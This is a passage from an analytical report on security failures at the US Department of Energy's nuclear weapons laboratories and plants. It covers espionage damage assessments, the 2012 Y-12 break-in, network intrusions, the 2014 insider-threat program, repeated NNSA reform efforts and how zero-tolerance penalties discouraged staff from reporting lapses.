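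There were few counterintelligence officers, and some did the job part-time. DOE budgeted $3.7 million for counterintelligence in fiscal year 1997 but spent only $2.3 million. The FBI had lent the department two agents but withdrew them in 1994 after they complained that they had too little access to do anything about foreign visitors.

None of this shows how many secrets visitors learned. Most came to do open research, and Rudman's panel wanted the visits to continue because some foreign scientists had made almost irreplaceable contributions. But the figures show that DOE was poorly placed to notice if something went wrong. For example, hosts were supposed to report on each visit within 30 days, but GAO found in 1988 that few met the deadline and some never reported at all.

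### How much China gained

The fiercest argument about losses concerned China. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999) describes the unclassified report that a House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox published in May 1999. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats had unanimously adopted the classified version. According to the summary in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Nuclear Spying Allegations* (1999), the committee asserted that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons, including classified information on seven warheads.

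A month earlier the intelligence agencies had released the conclusions of their own damage assessment, which Cox's committee had recommended. Robert Walpole, the national intelligence officer for nuclear programs, led a team that included weapons designers from all three laboratories. Walpole told the team to distinguish what it knew from what it could not know and what it was only speculating about. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) lists the main findings:

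- China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and this had "probably accelerated" its work on future nuclear weapons.
- The information had helped Chinese designers avoid less promising approaches.
- China had also learned from its own research, foreign scientists, conferences, publications, press leaks and declassified documents. The team could not determine how much each source had contributed.
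- China's spying had not yet led to any apparent modernization of the nuclear force it had deployed.

A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment and agreed with it.

The two groups disagreed mainly about what the losses meant. They did not differ much on the number of warheads, since officials presenting the damage assessment acknowledged losses on several modern ones, as CBS News reported. "Information on" a warhead could be a few measurements or a full set of drawings, so a count of seven is little help in judging how much a Chinese designer could do with the information. Walpole's team tried to work out what China had done with it, which is harder to establish but more useful.

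Several specialists thought Cox's committee had overstated its case. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues at Stanford University called the report's language inflammatory and some of its allegations poorly supported. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had long worked with the US weapons program, wrote a commentary titled "Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads", which appears in the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) complained that the political controversy had overshadowed the damage assessment.

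President Clinton, by contrast, said on April 7, 1999, that China had at best "only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in fifteen years, according to the Congressional Research Service. His statement was consistent with the intelligence findings but omitted those about future weapons. Walpole's team thought the stolen information could help China put several independently aimed warheads on a future mobile missile. China had been able to do the same with its large existing missiles for years but had chosen not to.

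Rudman's panel endorsed the damage assessment, criticized both alarming and reassuring claims, and warned that the true damage might be "unknowable". The cautious assessment by Walpole's team is the better guide to the scale of the loss, because the team included warhead designers and was open about what it could not tell. But its finding about China's deployed missiles described the situation in 1999, and stolen design work can take many years to show up in a weapon.

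### The break-in at Y-12

The laboratories and plants had put much more effort into keeping intruders out. After a 1983 report on the danger of terrorism, DOE began a five-year program that roughly doubled its security budget and paid for guard towers, vehicle barriers, helicopters and alarms. By 1996 its inspector general had complained that Los Alamos kept more than four weapons for each of its armed guards. Rudman's panel found only a few cases in the laboratories' history of outsiders forcing their way in.

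The best-known break-in happened at Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. In the early hours of July 28, 2012, three peace activists reached the building that holds the plant's highly enriched uranium. They were Megan Rice, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed, according to Oak Ridge Today (2012). *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012) noted that one of them was an 82-year-old nun. Y-12 expected to spend about $150 million on security that year.

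The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how the defenses failed:

1. The activists cut through the outermost fence of the alarmed zone around the building, and alarms went off.
2. An officer inside the building checked with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose. The activists appeared on the screen, but the officer missed them.
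3. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
4. The activists cut the remaining fences and began hitting the building's wall with a hammer. Officers heard this and assumed it was maintenance work.
5. An officer drove to the scene and stayed in the vehicle, taking a phone call. By his own account, he noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered.
6. He did not draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived.

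They had time to deface the building with spray paint and blood, according to Security Magazine.

Some of the officers' seemingly absurd behavior was a response to ordinary conditions at the plant. False alarms were common enough that a senior NNSA official thought they might have made the guards complacent. Maintenance workers sometimes turned up in the dark without the guards knowing. A fixed camera covering the place where the activists got in had been broken for about six months, and nobody told the guards at the start of a shift which equipment was out of order.

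Y-12 had delayed repairs to its cameras because it classed them as "security significant" rather than "critical". The Pantex weapons plant in Texas classed the same sort of equipment as critical, and DOE wanted repairs to critical equipment started within 24 hours. While equipment was broken, Y-12 relied on substitutes such as sending an officer to look when an alarm went off. This can work for one faulty sensor, but Y-12 had a large backlog of repairs. Managers received a daily list of the failures but never assessed their combined effect.

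One company maintained the cameras and alarms, while another employed the guards under a separate contract. Federal officials told investigators that they could no longer press the first company to make repairs as long as it had identified the problems and put substitutes in place. Their reports to headquarters drew on the contractors' self-assessments, so NNSA considered Y-12 one of its better sites. A DOE inspection two months before the break-in had also concluded that the alarms were very likely to detect an intruder. They did detect the activists, but the inspectors had examined only the alarms, not how the guards would respond.

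The activists never got into the building, and there is no sign that any uranium was at risk from them. It is uncertain whether armed attackers could have got further. NNSA had left out an extra barrier around the building before it was finished in 2008. One official defended this by citing the building's strength, while others said the reason was money.

The government suspended nuclear operations at the plant, repaired the cameras and put the guards under the company that ran the site. But before a follow-up inspection, an inspector found a copy of the next day's test for the guards in a guard official's patrol vehicle, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. Three years after the break-in, the inspector general found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on new security systems without a comprehensive plan for making them work together, according to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the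 Ball on Security Upgrades*.

### Where fences help

Despite the intrusion at Y-12, walls, gates and guards make stealing uranium much harder, because a thief has to get it out of the building. They do less to protect information, which a person can memorize, photograph or send over a network while the original stays where it was. The spies Fuchs and Hall also had permission to pass through the gates, and did so every day.

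Even nuclear material is vulnerable to people who work with it. In 1994 DOE disclosed that it could not find 6,174 pounds of the nuclear material it had recorded over the previous fifty years. Officials generally blamed such shortfalls on imprecise measurements and residue stuck in machinery. That probably explains most of the missing material, but critics pointed out that an employee could steal a little at a time and stay within the measurement error.

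DOE weakened its own security by granting clearances too freely. In 1990 and 1991 its inspector general found that one laboratory had given Q clearances to more than 2,000 employees who did not need access to secrets. Some people had clearances only to shorten the walk from the parking lot to the office. Each unnecessary clearance let another person past the guards and added to the work of the investigators who were supposed to recheck everyone's background. In the late 1980s the investigators had a backlog of more than 120,000 cases.

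### Hackers and the SharePoint intrusion

With computer networks, an adversary no longer had to get past armed guards to steal nuclear know-how, as DOE was telling the president by 1996. Auditors found that anyone with internet access could reach systems holding sensitive but unclassified documents, and that staff were sending classified information through unclassified email. In 1986 inspectors had warned that users at one weapons laboratory could move secret files to the open part of the network undetected, and Wen Ho Lee did so seven years later.

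The usual defense is to disconnect secret computers from the internet, which removes the easiest way in. This depends on staff keeping secrets off the connected machines, and in 1998 DOE's analysts were still finding numerous cases where staff had failed to do so.

Hackers can do harm without reaching any weapons data. In June 2006 DOE officials disclosed that a hacker had broken into an unclassified NNSA system in Albuquerque and taken the names and Social Security numbers of 1,502 people who worked for the agency. A foreign intelligence service could use such a list to decide whom to approach. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Inquiry Report Relating to the Department of Energy's Response* (2006) recounts that witnesses told Congress the secretary of energy and the deputy secretary had not been fully informed.

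The latest major intrusion came through Microsoft SharePoint, a program that organizations use to store and share documents. Attackers had found flaws that let them run their own code on a victim's server and then steal data or install more malicious software. Microsoft named three Chinese groups that had been using the flaws since at least July 7, 2025 (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). The attacks affected about 400 organizations.

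DOE confirmed that NNSA was among the victims. In a statement quoted in Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025), DOE press secretary Ben Dietderich said that the attacks began affecting the department on July 18 and that the impact was minimal because most of its staff used Microsoft's cloud service instead of the vulnerable servers. The assurance that no classified or sensitive information was known to have been lost came from an unnamed person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025). The person spoke within a week of the attack, when investigators might not yet have known what the hackers had copied.

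In October, reports emerged that hackers had also used SharePoint to enter the Kansas City parts plant. Accounts differ on who did it and when. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* dates the intrusion to August and lists Chinese state hackers and Russian criminals as suspects. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* dates it to July 18, a day before Microsoft released fixes.

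What went wrong depends on when the intrusion happened. If it was on July 18, the plant could not have installed a fix, because none existed. It could only have limited what an intruder would find on the server, or noticed the intrusion quickly. If it was in August, the fix had been available for at least two weeks, and the plant was at fault for not installing it. The public still does not know which files the intruders could reach, whether they copied any, or how long they had access.

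DOE was still finding weaknesses in its defenses in June 2026, when its inspector general released an audit by the accounting firm KPMG that identified eight areas for improvement in cybersecurity and computer management (Edwards, 2026, *Audit Identifies 8 Improvement Areas in DOE Cybersecurity & IT Governance Program*).

### The insider-threat program

DOE set up a program in 2014 to deal with threats from insiders, which fences and firewalls leave open. It is meant to bring together warning signs about employees, contractors and trusted visitors that different offices might each see only in part. For example, a security office might know that someone had broken a rule on handling documents, while counterintelligence officers knew that the same person had an unreported foreign contact.

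More than eight years later, DOE still had not put seven of the program's required measures in place, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023). Independent reviewers had given the department nearly 50 findings and recommendations, but it did not formally track what it did about them. It also was not making sure that employees were trained to spot and report a possible insider threat.

Responsibility for the program was also divided, which was the problem it was supposed to solve. Its senior official worked in the security office, while the people who analyzed and responded to incidents worked in counterintelligence, which reported separately to the secretary of energy. DOE's budget had no dedicated money for the contractor-run weapons sites to do their part of the program's work, even though most of the people with access to weapons secrets work there.

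GAO made seven recommendations, separate from the seven missing measures. In December 2024 DOE rewrote its order on insider threats, putting the analysis center under the program's senior official and spelling out what contractors had to do. By April 2025 GAO counted the new order as progress, but its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) still listed insider threats among the department's priority problems. By May 2026 GAO had closed five of the seven recommendations. DOE had only partly dealt with the other two, which were to track reviewers' findings and to work out what staff, money and technology the program needed.

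GAO closed four of those five because of the instructions in the new order. Those instructions are a reasonable basis for judging whether DOE has fixed its rules, but they are weaker evidence that a supervisor at Los Alamos or Livermore would now report a worrying colleague, or that anyone would connect the report with what another office knew.

Meanwhile, NNSA has fewer federal employees to oversee its roughly 70,000 contractor staff. GAO found that the agency had 1,991 federal employees at its peak early in fiscal year 2025 and had lost 236 of them, or 11.9 percent, by the second quarter of fiscal year 2026. As a result, the agency has cut back its oversight of nuclear material security, according to *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026).

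## Why no one was responsible and reforms did not last

DOE had early warning of many of these weaknesses, and several secretaries of energy tried to act on it. In June 1999, a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by Warren Rudman, gave the best-known explanation of why so little changed.

### Ninety days of interviews

President Clinton asked for the report on March 18, 1999, ten days after Los Alamos fired Lee. He wanted to know how the espionage threat to the laboratories had changed over twenty years, what the government had done about it, and what else it should do. Three other board members joined Rudman: Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency; the physicist Sidney Drell; and Stephen Friedman, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs. In 90 days they and their staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses, reviewed more than 700 documents,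 and visited the three weapons laboratories and the plants at Pantex and Oak Ridge. The report was the first the board had written for the public.

Rudman's panel blamed both DOE's structure and its culture. It described a department "saturated with cynicism", where many managers' attitudes to security ranged from grudging acceptance to "smug disregard". It concluded that DOE was "incapable of reforming itself", even under an energetic secretary. The panel thought that reorganizing the department might be necessary but would almost certainly not be enough.

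This was a verdict on management, and Clinton had not asked the panel to decide whether anyone had spied or how far stolen secrets had helped another country build weapons. The panel wrote that in most cases the record supported "plausible inferences" about espionage at the laboratories, not proof, and that the hard evidence pointed to only sporadic penetrations by foreign intelligence services. Readers can easily miss this because the panel's language was so strong. The panel had good evidence that secrets could leak unnoticed, but inconclusive evidence of actual damage.

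The panel's method also made a harsh verdict more likely. Many of the documents it used were earlier criticisms by auditors and inspectors, who seldom report on offices that work well. The panel promised not to name its witnesses, so outsiders can't tell which of them had a stake in DOE's internal disputes. Still, GAO, the FBI and DOE's own security staff had been making much the same complaints for years, and they had no obvious shared reason to invent them.

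### "It depends"

Until DOE reorganized in early 1999, Sandia alone answered to nine of the department's security organizations. When Rudman's panel asked senior DOE officials whom they reported to, they always said "It depends." Someone working at a DOE site might report to headquarters in Washington, a field office in another state, a private contractor, a university research leader, or a laboratory director on another floor.

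The oversight staff was large relative to the control it achieved. About 55 federal employees in a local office oversaw Sandia. They answered to an Albuquerque office with about 1,300 staff, one of eleven field offices that together employed about 6,000. Headquarters had nearly 5,000 more, and several of its program offices also monitored Sandia's contracts. The panel contrasted this with the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and operates American spy satellites. About 250 contract officers there managed more than 1,000 contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. Line managers were accountable for any breach, contractors could lose fees, and a security official had a vote in decisions at every level.

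The comparison with the satellite agency suggests that a secret program can manage with far fewer overseers. But the panel acknowledged that a satellite builder is not much like a weapons laboratory, and it relied on the opinion of one senior CIA official when it praised the agency's security.

Extra overseers can make a laboratory less secure. If nine offices send instructions and none of them controls the laboratory's managers, someone who neglects one instruction can usually say they were following another. An office that notices a problem can assume that somebody else is dealing with it, as several did before the hard drives disappeared at Los Alamos in 2000.

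The overseers also had few penalties to use. A 1998 government review reported that DOE had no adequate way to reward or punish a contractor for its daily security, short of canceling the entire contract. DOE was not going to cancel the Los Alamos contract over an unlocked safe, so small failures had few consequences for the contractor. DOE's own security staff had said in the early 1990s that the department seldom held people responsible for disregarding security requirements, whether deliberately or not.

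The problem was older than DOE. In 1949 the security director of the Atomic Energy Commission resigned, complaining that the field offices were so independent that his job was little more than advisory. DOE's creation in 1977 made the problem worse by merging more than 40 agencies and organizations, many of which kept their old structures. Headquarters then kept reassigning responsibility for security, as the chronology compiled by Rudman's panel shows.

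| Date | What happened at DOE headquarters |
|---|---|
| 1977 | An independent group finds protection at sensitive sites ineffective, while DOE's security office gives the same sites passing grades |
| 1982 | GAO urges DOE to bring back a high-level independent group |
| 1984 | DOE makes one office the "single focal point" for security |
| 1990 | The secretary moves intelligence work out of the defense programs office |
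| 1994 | DOE staff report that no single office is responsible for security |
| 1995 | DOE puts counterintelligence under the intelligence office |
| 1998 | President Clinton orders DOE to separate the two |
| 1999 | The secretary creates another central security office |

Oversight in Congress was just as divided. At least fifteen committees claimed jurisdiction over some part of DOE's work, and the department spent money in more than 50 congressional districts.

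### Waiting out the secretary

DOE had nine secretaries in its first 22 years. They stayed about two and a half years on average, and their deputies less than two. Rudman's panel thought officials at DOE and the laboratories had learned to defeat reforms by waiting. After a scandal or a critical report, the secretary would appoint a panel, and DOE would create a new office or rule on its advice. Then the secretary would leave, the successor would have other priorities, and the staff would go back to their old habits, often within a year or two of the change.

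The reforms of James Watkins, who became secretary in 1989, followed this cycle. In December 1990 his task force criticized almost every aspect of DOE's security management. Two years later a new administration took office and the reforms "all but evaporated", in the panel's words. Officials told the panel that Watkins's successor, Hazel O'Leary, had promoted openness and ended some of his security programs. This was partly a deliberate change of policy, so the officials who supposedly waited Watkins out don't deserve all the blame. Watkins had also tried to simplify DOE's chain of command. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO found that DOE abandoned the attempt when field and laboratory staff grew frustrated at having to report to both program and staff offices.

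In November 1996 Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis met the laboratory directors and the heads of the field offices. He told them to tighten controls on foreign visitors and strengthen counterintelligence, and he asked the laboratories to assess the threats they faced. These measures lapsed after Curtis left.

In September 1997 a government counterintelligence board reported that DOE had carried out few of the recommendations from past studies. The heads of the CIA and FBI told Energy Secretary Federico Peña that reforming DOE from within looked difficult, if not impossible. Several officials wanted an order from the president because they feared that "if the Secretary spoke, the bureaucracy wouldn't listen". On February 11, 1998, Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61. It gave DOE a separate counterintelligence office, led by a senior FBI executive with direct access to the secretary,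 and required DOE to write counterintelligence goals into the laboratories' contracts.

Even then, progress was slow:

1. The FBI executive started work on April 1 and had 90 days to study the problem.
2. Peña resigned on June 30, and the executive delivered his study the next day.
3. Bill Richardson became secretary on August 18.
4. Richardson sent the White House an action plan on November 13, five months after the directive's deadline.
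5. The laboratories received their instructions on March 4, 1999, more than a year after Clinton had signed the order.

Meanwhile, officials argued about which laboratories the program covered and who should take polygraph tests. Some refused to help and said, "It won't work." The White House budget office repeatedly resisted paying for the reforms.

Rudman's panel took this as evidence that DOE was "still unconvinced of Presidential authority". That seems a little unfair, since the department had no permanent secretary for seven weeks and the panel itself accepted that Richardson needed time. By mid-June 1999 DOE had reportedly carried out most of what the directive required. DOE could evidently change under combined pressure from the president, the FBI and a public scandal, but such pressure rarely lasts.

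### The security czar

On May 11, 1999, Richardson announced a new Office of Security and Emergency Operations, which would report directly to him. Its head, known as the "security czar", would be in charge of security policy and computer security throughout DOE.

The czar had less authority than the title suggested. DOE nominally spent more than $800 million a year on securing its weapons work, but much of that money belonged to programs that other officials ran. The czar also needed approval from a new Field Management Council before issuing policy, but had no seat on it, and most of its members managed programs that the policy would affect. Rudman's panel supported Richardson's efforts but doubted that they would outlast him. It pointed out that even after a shutdown of the laboratories' classified computers that spring, an employee could still copy weapons data to a tape and walk out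 with it, as Lee had.

GAO was also doubtful. It noted that Richardson's new reporting lines resembled the ones DOE had abandoned after Watkins, and predicted that such "piecemeal" changes would fail.

The czar's appointment may even have added to the confusion, because it strengthened Los Alamos managers' belief that DOE was responsible for the hard drives.

### NNSA's difficult start

Rudman's panel wanted a reform that the next secretary couldn't undo. It proposed an agency that only an act of Congress could change, with its own lawyers, budget staff and security chief. The director would serve for at least five years, on a schedule that did not coincide with presidential elections. The panel also wanted to cut all ties between the weapons laboratories and DOE's field offices.

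Congress created NNSA through that year's defense bill. Representative John Dingell, who had warned President Reagan about security at the laboratories in 1986, tried to send the bill back to the negotiators, but the House rejected the move 281 to 139. When Clinton signed the bill on October 5, 1999, he announced that Richardson would perform the duties of the new agency's head until further notice. Richardson could also give DOE officials second jobs inside NNSA. Two weeks later, Richardson told senators that the plan was "unworkable", according to the Congressional Research Service.

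The agency that Congress had designed to be separate from DOE therefore began with DOE's secretary in charge and room for DOE officials in its offices. It also kept the field offices. Richardson had an understandable motive besides any wish to protect his own power. Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces, argued in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (2016) that no secretary could be expected to give up control of a mission that accounted for more than 40 percent of the department's budget. The secretary must also personally certify to the president each year that the weapons are safe, secure and working. Mies thought Congress had been naive to expect a lasting solution from a new organization alone.

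### A new contractor at Los Alamos

The government also tried changing the contractor. In June 2006, after years of security and management scandals at Los Alamos, Los Alamos National Security took over from the University of California. The university became a member of the new company, along with Bechtel, a large engineering firm.

Four months later the police found classified documents from the laboratory in a mobile home. This is weak evidence against the new company, which had inherited the laboratory's computers and most of its staff. The change did make the threat of losing a contract more believable, because contractors now knew that the government would take away even the Los Alamos contract. But when a new company takes over, the managers who leave are mainly senior ones, and most employees keep their jobs and habits.

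### Two later panels

By 2014 Congress wanted to know whether NNSA itself had worked. It gave the question to a twelve-member panel led by Mies and Norman Augustine, a former head of the weapons maker Lockheed Martin. In March Augustine and Mies, in *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, told a House subcommittee that the "NNSA experiment" had failed. They described five disorders:

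- National leaders had lost interest in nuclear weapons after the Cold War.
- NNSA's relationship with DOE had produced duplicate staffs and confused authority.
- Chains of command were unclear, and managers were poor at estimating costs.
- Trust between the government and its contractors had broken down.
- NNSA worked badly with the Defense Department, its main customer.

They were judging whether NNSA could deliver weapons work and new buildings on time and within budget. They hardly considered leaks and break-ins, so "failed" should not be read as a finding about security. They also praised NNSA's scientific work on the aging stockpile. *New NNSA Chief 'Categorically Rejects' Suggestion That Agency Is 'Failed Experiment'* (Jacobson, 2014) reported that Frank Klotz, the head of NNSA, "categorically" rejected the "failed" verdict and said it was hurting recruitment.

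The panel's final report called for replacing NNSA with an Office of Nuclear Security inside DOE. The secretary would set policy, and a director with a term of at least six years would carry it out. This panel wanted to put the weapons program firmly back under the secretary, whereas fifteen years earlier, in 1999, another panel had wanted to protect it from the department. Both wanted a director who would stay long enough to complete the work.

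Mies said the 2014 panel had inherited about 50 earlier studies, many with similar findings, and that its own contained "little new". Some of the advice kept meeting the same objections. Rudman's panel had wanted secretaries of energy to have experience in national security, and the 2014 panel wanted them to have a background in nuclear security. Jacobson (2015) reported that in February 2015 the secretary's advisers failed to approve a letter supporting the 2014 findings, because some of them thought the recommended background would constrain future presidents.

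That same month a commission on all 17 of DOE's national laboratories reached similar conclusions. Cohon, Glauthier and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Interim Report* that reports over 40 years had made strikingly consistent criticisms, which DOE had mostly failed to act on effectively. They blamed "broken trust" between DOE and the laboratories, which led the department to check individual decisions instead of judging overall results. For example, the law required DOE to review every research project that laboratory directors funded from their discretionary budgets, a total of 1,662 projects in fiscal year 2014. The commission also found that nobody had continuing responsibility for making sure DOE carried out reforms.

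The two groups' agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Augustine and the commission's co-chair, TJ Glauthier, served on both. Mies also sat on the boards of governors of Los Alamos and Livermore while recommending fewer audits of contractors. Their advice may still be right, but the people who ran the laboratories had a good deal to gain from it.

Rudman's panel had complained that DOE neglected security, while these later groups complained that it supervised the laboratories too closely. Both complaints can be true, because a manager who doesn't know who is in charge may ask everyone for permission, and an office that doesn't answer for the results can refuse at little risk to itself. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) describes earlier studies which found that overlapping authority had made procedures inefficient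 and too risk-averse.

In 2016 Congress finally created a panel to monitor the reforms, and in 2020 the panel reported that NNSA had taken several steps to address the 2014 criticisms, according to the National Academies. But GAO found in 2025 that NNSA still lacked the goals and data to judge its latest management reforms.

### The August 2026 cut in directives

DOE writes many of its directives, or standing orders, into the laboratories' contracts. On August 13, 2026, the department announced that it was updating these rules to give scientists more time for research. *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright as saying that DOE was "removing unnecessary barriers". The department cited more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO and others, and promised to keep rigorous safety and security standards.

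Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that the first phase revised or canceled about 58 directives. Of these, 34 applied to Berkeley, a DOE laboratory that does not design weapons. The project was previously called Project Velocity, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026). In a related change, Wright raised the limit on construction projects that laboratories can approve under delegated authority, from $50 million to $300 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

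These changes return some of the independence the laboratories had lost. The mood in the weapons program had already shifted. *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), a paper from CGSR, a research center at Livermore, describes a new sense of urgency as the laboratories move from maintaining old weapons to developing new ones.

DOE has tightened some rules while loosening others. In February 2026 it replaced a 1992 intelligence order with a broader one that covers insider threats and foreigners' access and requires counterintelligence measures in contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Records Management Program* (2026) also preserves NNSA's power to set its own policies unless the secretary objects. The weapons laboratories may therefore end up with stricter rules than Berkeley.

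An earlier campaign against burdensome rules came closer to the subjects of past scandals. According to the reporter George Lobsenz, DOE's independent oversight office wanted to eliminate half of the directives it was responsible for and proposed changing the rules on foreign visitors and on tracking computer disks.

Having fewer rules could still improve security. Baker and Hamilton thought the number of rules was confusing, and Rudman's panel wanted contracts to set security standards and let each laboratory decide how to meet them. But the panel also wanted DOE to check the results and withhold fees from any laboratory that failed, which will be harder now that NNSA has fewer federal staff.

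### Were the scientists too arrogant?

Many of the officials whom Rudman's panel interviewed blamed the culture of the weapons laboratories. Nuclear scientists work on problems that few administrators understand, so they can easily conclude that a rule from Washington is the work of somebody who doesn't know what the laboratory does. The panel collected some striking examples:

- Officials at one laboratory refused at first to fix a security weakness because nobody had calculated the probability of a loss.
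- Another laboratory, told to check its outgoing email for secrets, checked the messages but not the attachments.
- A safe with weapons data was found unsecured in an area that foreign visitors often used. A manager reportedly suggested that this was not a real lapse, because a person had to jiggle the lock to open it.

Attitudes like these would explain why reorganizations achieved so little, since the same people kept working under new offices. Richardson's policy of zero tolerance for security lapses, intentional or not, was partly an attempt to change these attitudes.

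But scientists had little to do with several of the failures after 2000. The 2006 failure involved an archivist, and the 2012 failure at Y-12 involved guards and maintenance staff. Even in 1998, much of the resistance to Clinton's directive came from officials at DOE headquarters and the White House budget office. If "culture" is defined broadly enough to include guards who ignore alarms and officials who protect their own authority, it no longer means scientists' arrogance.

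### Was the organization chart to blame?

The case for blaming the organizational structure is stronger. Unclear responsibility helped cause the hard drive and Y-12 failures. It also worried the 2002 commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, which wanted line management to answer for security.

NNSA's Naval Reactors program, which develops the nuclear engines for submarines and aircraft carriers, has a single clear chain of command and a director who serves for eight years. Augustine and Mies called its performance world class, although it answered to the same energy secretaries and the same Congress as the rest of the agency. They were praising its engineering rather than its secrecy, and it does much less open research than Los Alamos. Still, its success is strong evidence that good management is possible inside DOE.

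NNSA looks like strong evidence against this explanation, because serious lapses continued after Congress changed the organization chart. Defenders of the explanation can reply that the government never really tried the new structure. The 2014 panel's final report agreed, blaming "inadequate implementation of the legislation", in a passage quoted in Ploughshares' *Advisory Panel*. A reform's supporters can nearly always make this kind of argument, but here they have a point, because Clinton put the secretary in charge of NNSA on the day he signed the law. The more serious problem for them is that presidents and secretaries had good reasons to weaken NNSA's independence and would probably do the same to another agency like it.

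### Did the incentives reward the wrong things?

A weapons laboratory earns money and prestige from research and weapons work. Good security takes time away from both and has no visible product. Rudman's panel found that competition for contracts and talent had distracted managers from security, and that DOE's programs could divert security money to other uses. DOE's security spending fell by roughly a third in the decade before the report, even though the panel thought the threat was growing. Energy secretaries also had weak incentives to improve security, since they rarely get credit when no secrets go missing.

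This explanation accounts for the timing of the reforms better than the scientists' attitudes or the organization chart do, and it doesn't require anybody to be arrogant or confused. During a scandal, neglecting security can end a career, so people take security seriously. A few years later, the same neglect has almost no consequences for them, while missing a warhead deadline still has serious ones.

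NNSA could have corrected this through the annual grades that affect contractors' fees, but before the Y-12 break-in it relied on the contractors' reports about themselves. Mies said award fees had diverted "substantial energy and resources" from the work, and wanted fixed fees instead. An internal NNSA report also warned that annual award fees could put national security in conflict with a company's profits (Leone, 2022, *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts*).

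These fees reward a good grade, which a contractor can earn without being secure. If nobody notices a theft, the contractor loses no money. A contractor that searches hard for its own lapses will find more of them and may be paid less as a result.

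## How punishment affected the reporting of lapses

A contractor that reports its own lapses risks losing part of its fee, and an employee who does so can lose a clearance or a job or, in the worst case, go to prison. In September 2000 Baker and Hamilton argued that fear of such penalties had become a security problem at Los Alamos. People who expect prosecution stop volunteering information, so their overseers don't learn what is going wrong.

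### The zero-tolerance policy

Energy Secretary Richardson announced a zero-tolerance security policy on May 11, 1999, two months after Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee. The policy was milder on paper than its name suggests. A fact sheet attached to the Department of Energy's *Richardson Unveils Security Reform Package* (1999) reserved immediate suspension for intentional or reckless breaches that created a significant risk to national security, and for breaches that showed willful disregard for the rules. Someone who mislaid a document by honest mistake did not face automatic suspension.

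But the main text of the announcement left out the words "intentional or reckless". By January 2000 the Department of Energy was describing the policy as zero tolerance for any violation that could put sensitive information at risk (DOE, *Security in DOE*, 2000). Employees who had heard "zero tolerance" and knew that Lee was in solitary confinement had little reason to rely on a fact sheet.

### What Baker and Hamilton heard

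Richardson asked for the review on June 13, 2000, while the emergency team's hard drives were still missing. Baker and Hamilton interviewed dozens of people inside and outside DOE, used a questionnaire, visited Los Alamos and Sandia, and read earlier studies. On August 8 they held two roundtable sessions at Los Alamos with members of the weapons design division and the emergency team, and promised not to name anyone. They avoided employees who might have been involved in the loss so they would not interfere with the criminal investigation.

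They found that the staff was frightened. FBI agents had put up crime-scene tape in the offices, and prosecutors were questioning employees before a grand jury. Some employees had taken out second mortgages to pay their lawyers.

Baker and Hamilton thought that good oversight depends on inspectors reporting weaknesses and staff explaining how each one arose and helping to fix it. If prosecutors might use their explanations against them, employees will justify themselves or say nothing. The weakness then remains, and inspectors are less likely to find the next one. Baker and Hamilton wrote that once people fear prison for a security error, any hope that they will volunteer information "is annihilated". They still wanted the government to prosecute real crimes but objected to treating lapses in general as criminal. They recommended ending zero tolerance in information security so that employees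 could report incidents without fear of undue reprisals.

One employee at the August sessions said that three or four years earlier, DOE's Albuquerque office had encouraged staff to report more violations, and "we were naive enough to believe it". The number of incidents shot up, and then officials "started coming after us". Another employee said that the overseers had been partners a year earlier and were now policemen. Someone said they would once have tried to work with the security staff but no longer planned to talk to anybody, and admitted that this was bad for security.

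Baker and Hamilton selected this testimony as representative, but they did not say how many people agreed or compare the number of reports before and after the crackdown. Angry employees may also blame their main grievance for unrelated troubles. One said that the emphasis on punishment had driven away half of the laboratory's computing-science staff in three years. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* also described an exodus from the main computer-science group, but attributed it to better-paid jobs in private companies. The story about Albuquerque is more useful, because DOE could have checked it against its own incident records.

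The laboratory's spokesman, Jim Danneskiold, told the newspaper that employees who thought a report could lead to a criminal investigation would "think twice about reporting". This is plausible, but the hard-drive case doesn't prove it, because Baker and Hamilton didn't interview the people most likely to know why the team was slow to report the loss.

The effect of zero tolerance is also hard to separate from the effects of Lee's prosecution, the wildfire and the hard-drive investigation, which all came within little more than a year of the new policy. The fear employees described was mostly of the FBI and federal prosecutors, whom the energy secretary does not control. Ending zero tolerance would have reduced the threat of suspension, but employees could still have gone to prison.

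### A simple model of the decision to report

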